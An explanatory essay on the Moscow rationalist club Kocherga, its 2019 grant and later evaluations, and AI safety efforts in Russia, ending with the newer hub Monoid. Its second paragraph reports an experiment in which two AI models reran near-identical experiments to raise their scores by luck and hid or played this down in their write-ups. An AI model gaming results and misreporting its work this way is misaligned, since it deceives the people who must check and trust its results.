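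The evidence on his other main worry, AI that speeds up AI research, is mixed. Import AI judged that models could already automate a major part of the work, because they write so much of the code. Coming up with new ideas seems harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither had seen.

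OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and seems to have managed even that by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it.

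This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been "exceptionally fast". Still, this case counts against the view that AI could already run AI research without people. It is also a warning about what such research might be like, since people had to check every result.

Forecasters disagree about how long this obstacle will last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks it will then match the best experts in every field by 2030, "plausibly as early as next year". In the conversation Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest,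 put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

Turchin's paper quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2018 as giving about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that in November 2026 Christiano saw a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless AI companies slowed down. That year would end about a month after the organisers' ten years. But Christiano, Patel and Kokotajlo are all talking about superintelligence or something very close to it, while Turchin's talk was about the dangers that might come first.

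## What the club did for AI safety: the organiser's, the funder's and the evaluator's views

Kocherga's largest room held 40 people, so an AI talk there could reach only a small audience. If the club mattered to AI safety, it was probably because some visitors later took up the work themselves. Matyukhin thought this was happening. Oliver Habryka, who recommended a $50,000 grant to the club in 2019, hoped it would. Two years later, Sempere judged that the grant had gone about as well as expected. But none of the three names anyone who went to work on AI safety because of Kocherga.

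### What Matyukhin told donors

In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Matyukhin gave English-speaking readers several reasons to fund the club, most of them unrelated to AI. He wrote that many people would miss the club if it closed, and that it cost less to run in Moscow than it would in a large American city because rents, salaries and taxes were lower. His last reason was that the club probably helped even the rationalists in the US. It got more people interested in rationality, and some of them would then become involved in effective altruism or AI safety, or move to America. He added that this was hard to measure.

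He didn't try to measure it, even roughly. He mentioned visitors who had changed careers or found jobs through the club, but didn't say what the jobs were. His plans for the next few years included 300 to 500 workshop students a year and new rationality spaces in other Russian cities, but none of these plans concerned AI specifically.

The club was cheap to fund. Matyukhin thought $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, would make its survival fairly secure and pay for another member of staff. Cheap rent is a reason to fund a club in Moscow rather than one in New York, but it doesn't show whether a club is a good way to get people into AI safety.

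Matyukhin told donors that Kocherga was short of money, not talent, but money may not have been the main obstacle for effective altruism in Russia. He thought the movement could be much more active if it had one enthusiastic person with managerial skills and about ten hours a week to spare. He sometimes considered doing it himself, but he already had three or four roles. He admitted that he had little experience of hiring and might be underestimating what it could achieve.

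The members who put AI safety first were unlikely to fill the gap, since most of them wanted to study and then leave for MIRI or somewhere like it. That fits what Matyukhin told his American readers, because a Moscow member who moves to California to work on alignment is a gain for the field. But the club was least likely to keep the members who cared most about AI, which may be one reason it held so few talks on the subject.

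### The application for a permanent hub

The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 21 grants in March 2019, worth $875,150 in total, and explained them in *April 2019* (2019). Kocherga's grant was as large as MIRI's.

Matyukhin's team wrote in its application that many cities have an effective altruist group that meets once a month, while a few have much larger communities, which the team thought were also far more productive. Small groups have trouble growing that large, and the team argued that they need infrastructure to do so, meaning staff, regular events and software. It proposed that Kocherga build this infrastructure in Moscow and become a working model for other cities.

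The applicants wanted to hire two more people and improve the rationality workshops. They also planned a website where members could announce private meetups or find partners for coaching. They needed help with running costs until the club could support itself.

The applicants don't mention AI in the passages that the fund published. They come closest when they claim that closing the gap would benefit effective altruism and therefore "the long-term future of humanity". They do use the word "alignment", but about people, because they wanted to avoid building a big community whose members called themselves effective altruists without sharing the movement's virtues. So the case for AI safety depended on whether a larger and better-organised community in Moscow would produce more people who worked on it, which Habryka had to judge for himself.

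### Habryka's reasons and worries

Habryka was one of the fund's managers and also worked on LessWrong. He found the Russian community "surprisingly big" and took its size as a sign that at least some of its organisers were competent. The achievements he listed were the translations of the Sequences and HPMOR, the crowdfunding campaign for the printed novel, and Kocherga, whose events drew about 100 people a week.

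Only the last of these was mainly the work of the team he was funding. Other people ran LessWrong.ru, and Mikhail Samin launched the crowdfunding campaign. The translations and the campaign are better evidence that Russia had capable rationalists than of what another $50,000 would do at the club.

The club's culture seems to have impressed Habryka more. In his experience, the best sign that a community was worth supporting was how much it did to improve its members' judgement, and Kocherga had put serious effort into this. He also saw some value in an active group that could take opportunities open only to Russian speakers, especially in policy on AI alignment and other global risks, though he found that kind of work hard to evaluate. In the work he felt able to judge, he expected nearly all the intellectual progress to happen in English, so he thought it mattered more that talented people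 could get from Russia to the existing communities abroad. He hoped the grant would make this easier.

The funder knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, though he thought the language barrier was a big part of the reason. He was also uneasy about the community's wish to draw closer to effective altruism, because he thought some local and student groups had cared less about careful thinking after doing the same. The Kocherga team's good judgement on this point partly reassured him. Before making more grants like this one, he wanted to talk to the organisers and learn more about how the Russian groups worked.

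The language barrier is only a partial explanation. An American reader could easily miss a good essay in Russian, but language would not have stopped Habryka from noticing a Russian who had moved abroad and was doing alignment research in English. Those were the people he most wanted to see, and someone in his position had a good chance of hearing about them. In the club's defence, it had been open for only three and a half years, so a student who became interested in AI at a meetup in 2016 might well have still been at university.

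### Growth or survival

In the same write-up, Habryka called Kocherga "a financially self-sustaining anti-cafe". He thought Matyukhin's 2018 report suggested that the club had been largely self-sufficient for four years. The club had existed for less than four years, and Matyukhin had been covering its regular losses from his savings. According to the application, which Habryka quoted just above his comments, the club was not yet profitable.

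Calling the club "largely self-sufficient" is defensible, because on Matyukhin's figures customers paid for between 70% and slightly more than 100% of its costs. "Self-sustaining" would be defensible only if the finances had improved a great deal over the winter, and Matyukhin was still short of money that February.

The two descriptions lead to different estimates of what the grant bought. If the club could cover its own costs, it would have continued without the grant, and the Long-Term Future Fund was paying only for the extra staff, the website and better workshops. If the club was about to close, the fund was paying for everything that happened there afterwards.

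The second description is probably closer to the truth. The EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build up effective altruism, had already turned the club down, although Habryka thought the grant suited that fund slightly better. $50,000 would have covered losses of $1,000 to $3,000 a month for between 17 months and a little over four years, so there was also room for some growth.

### Sempere's evaluation

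In June 2021 Sempere reviewed the fund's grants from late 2018 and early 2019, after the recipients had had about two years to produce something. He looked up each grant briefly on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and consulted few other people. He aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
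| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere rated Kocherga "as successful as expected". He found the club hard to assess because he wasn't Russian, so he wrote to Matyukhin, who replied in some detail. Matyukhin described the club's survival and its move to Zoom, and said he had been somewhat burnt out but now felt more optimistic about the club's value to effective altruism. Sempere had little other evidence except the 2018 report, which Habryka had also used. All three views therefore rely largely on Matyukhin's account, which seems candid but is not neutral, since he was judging his own club.

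The rating also depends on what one expected of the grant. It succeeded if the aim was to keep Kocherga open, but there is much less evidence that it turned the club into a model for other cities. Sempere doesn't report whether the club hired two people or built the website. Habryka had counted about 100 attendees a week in 2019, and in 2021 Matyukhin reported 100 to 120 registrations a week. Since some people who register don't turn up, attendance had probably not grown, though holding it steady through a pandemic was an achievement. Sempere thought the case for the club's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

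Sempere had more evidence when he rated the grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and received $39,000 in the same round. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made afterwards averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected", but noted that the real test was whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and he couldn't tell. He couldn't tell this for Kocherga either, and he had no view counts for it.

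### Without Kocherga

People could disagree most about what the club's members would have done without it. In the same round as Kocherga's grant, the fund gave four people $30,000 each to do their own research on AI safety, so Kocherga received less than two of those grants combined. Its grant was probably a bargain if the club led even two or three people into the field who would otherwise have done something else, even though they would then have needed salaries. If its AI enthusiasts would have entered the field anyway, the club mostly gave them a pleasant place to meet.

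Many of them would probably have done so without the club. The Moscow group had drawn up to 50 people to meetings at Yandex before the club existed, and the translated Sequences were free online. Samin, who now runs two small nonprofits on AI governance and safety, had 21,000 copies of HPMOR printed, far more than the number of people who ever came to Kocherga regularly. EA Russia, a national group with organisers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, also made plans in late 2018 that gave technical AI safety outreach high priority and community growth only medium priority, roughly the reverse of Kocherga's application.

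People could also learn about AI safety at universities. HSE, a Moscow university, announced a talk in English, *It-lecture «IT- AI Safety»*, by Dmitry Krasheninnikov, a master's student in Amsterdam and visiting researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. HSE gave no year, but the talk was probably after September 2017, when he started at Amsterdam. Krasheninnikov was to introduce the field and then explain cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical account of how a machine might learn what people value. The talk was closer to machine learning than anything on Kocherga's known programme.

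The framework, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, is a game between a person and a robot. Both score points according to the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible preference and revises it after watching the person. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance each that the person wants coffee or tea. People who want coffee walk to the coffee machine 90% of the time, and people who want tea do so 10% of the time. If the person walks to the machine, the chance that they want coffee rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

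Because the person and the robot share a score, the person also has a reason to teach the robot, for instance by pointing at the machine instead of silently making a cup. But the robot needs an accurate model of how people behave. If the person was only going to clean the machine, the robot has become confident of a wrong conclusion.

A meetup could also leave someone's plans unchanged. Vardanian, the engineer interviewed at the Saint Petersburg meetup in 2018, was about to attend a summer school on alignment, mainly because it coincided with another trip. He saw no point in discussing an AI much cleverer than people, since nobody could guess what it would do. He was more afraid of states and companies using weaker systems to gain power. He doubted that new oversight bodies would help, and when asked about his plans in AI safety, he said he would keep working on AI itself. He is one person,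 and not a Kocherga member, but his case shows why attendance would be a poor measure of the club's effect.

The best argument for Kocherga is that people saw the same group every week, which a website or a single lecture could not offer. A reader who is half convinced by an essay and would do nothing about it alone may change degree after a year of arguing about it with friends. This is plausible, but neither the fund nor Sempere tested it by asking the 150 or so workshop graduates what they were doing now and whether the club had anything to do with it.

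The war later made such people harder to trace and their move abroad less certain. *Let Russians go abroad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a gifted Russian machine learning researcher who lost an AI safety grant because of sanctions.

### Monoid

Moscow again has an AI safety organisation, Monoid, which is more specialised than Kocherga was. According to LessWrong's *Monoid AI Safety Hub*, it runs study groups, technical courses, workshops and meetups. Its chief executive, the forum user meriton, also does independent conceptual research on AI safety. Some of Monoid's events would have suited Kocherga. For example, the theme of its *Moscow Secular Winter Solstice 2025* (2025) was human values, including where they come from and whether anything can be good for everyone, because a good AI should be aligned with human values.

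The courses are more technical. Monoid AI Safety Hub's *Announcement* invited applications for the hub's seventh course, on AI evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The free course was to run in Russian, online and in Moscow, from 14 March to 21 June 2026. Participants would spend five weeks on theory and programming exercises, mostly using Inspect, a free set of tools from the UK's AI Security Institute. They would also have to explain the reasons for their test designs in a research journal. They would then work for five weeks on a project with a mentor from the field.

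Monoid expected 100 to 150 participants, about as many people as finished Kocherga's workshops, which didn't cover AI, in two and a half years. The comparison slightly favours Monoid, because people drop out of free online courses more readily than out of a weekend they have paid for. AI was also a far bigger subject in 2026 than in 2018, so Monoid's numbers aren't evidence that Kocherga delayed such courses in Moscow or that they depended on it. Monoid's organisers don't mention Kocherga in their announcement, and there is no evidence that one grew out of the other.
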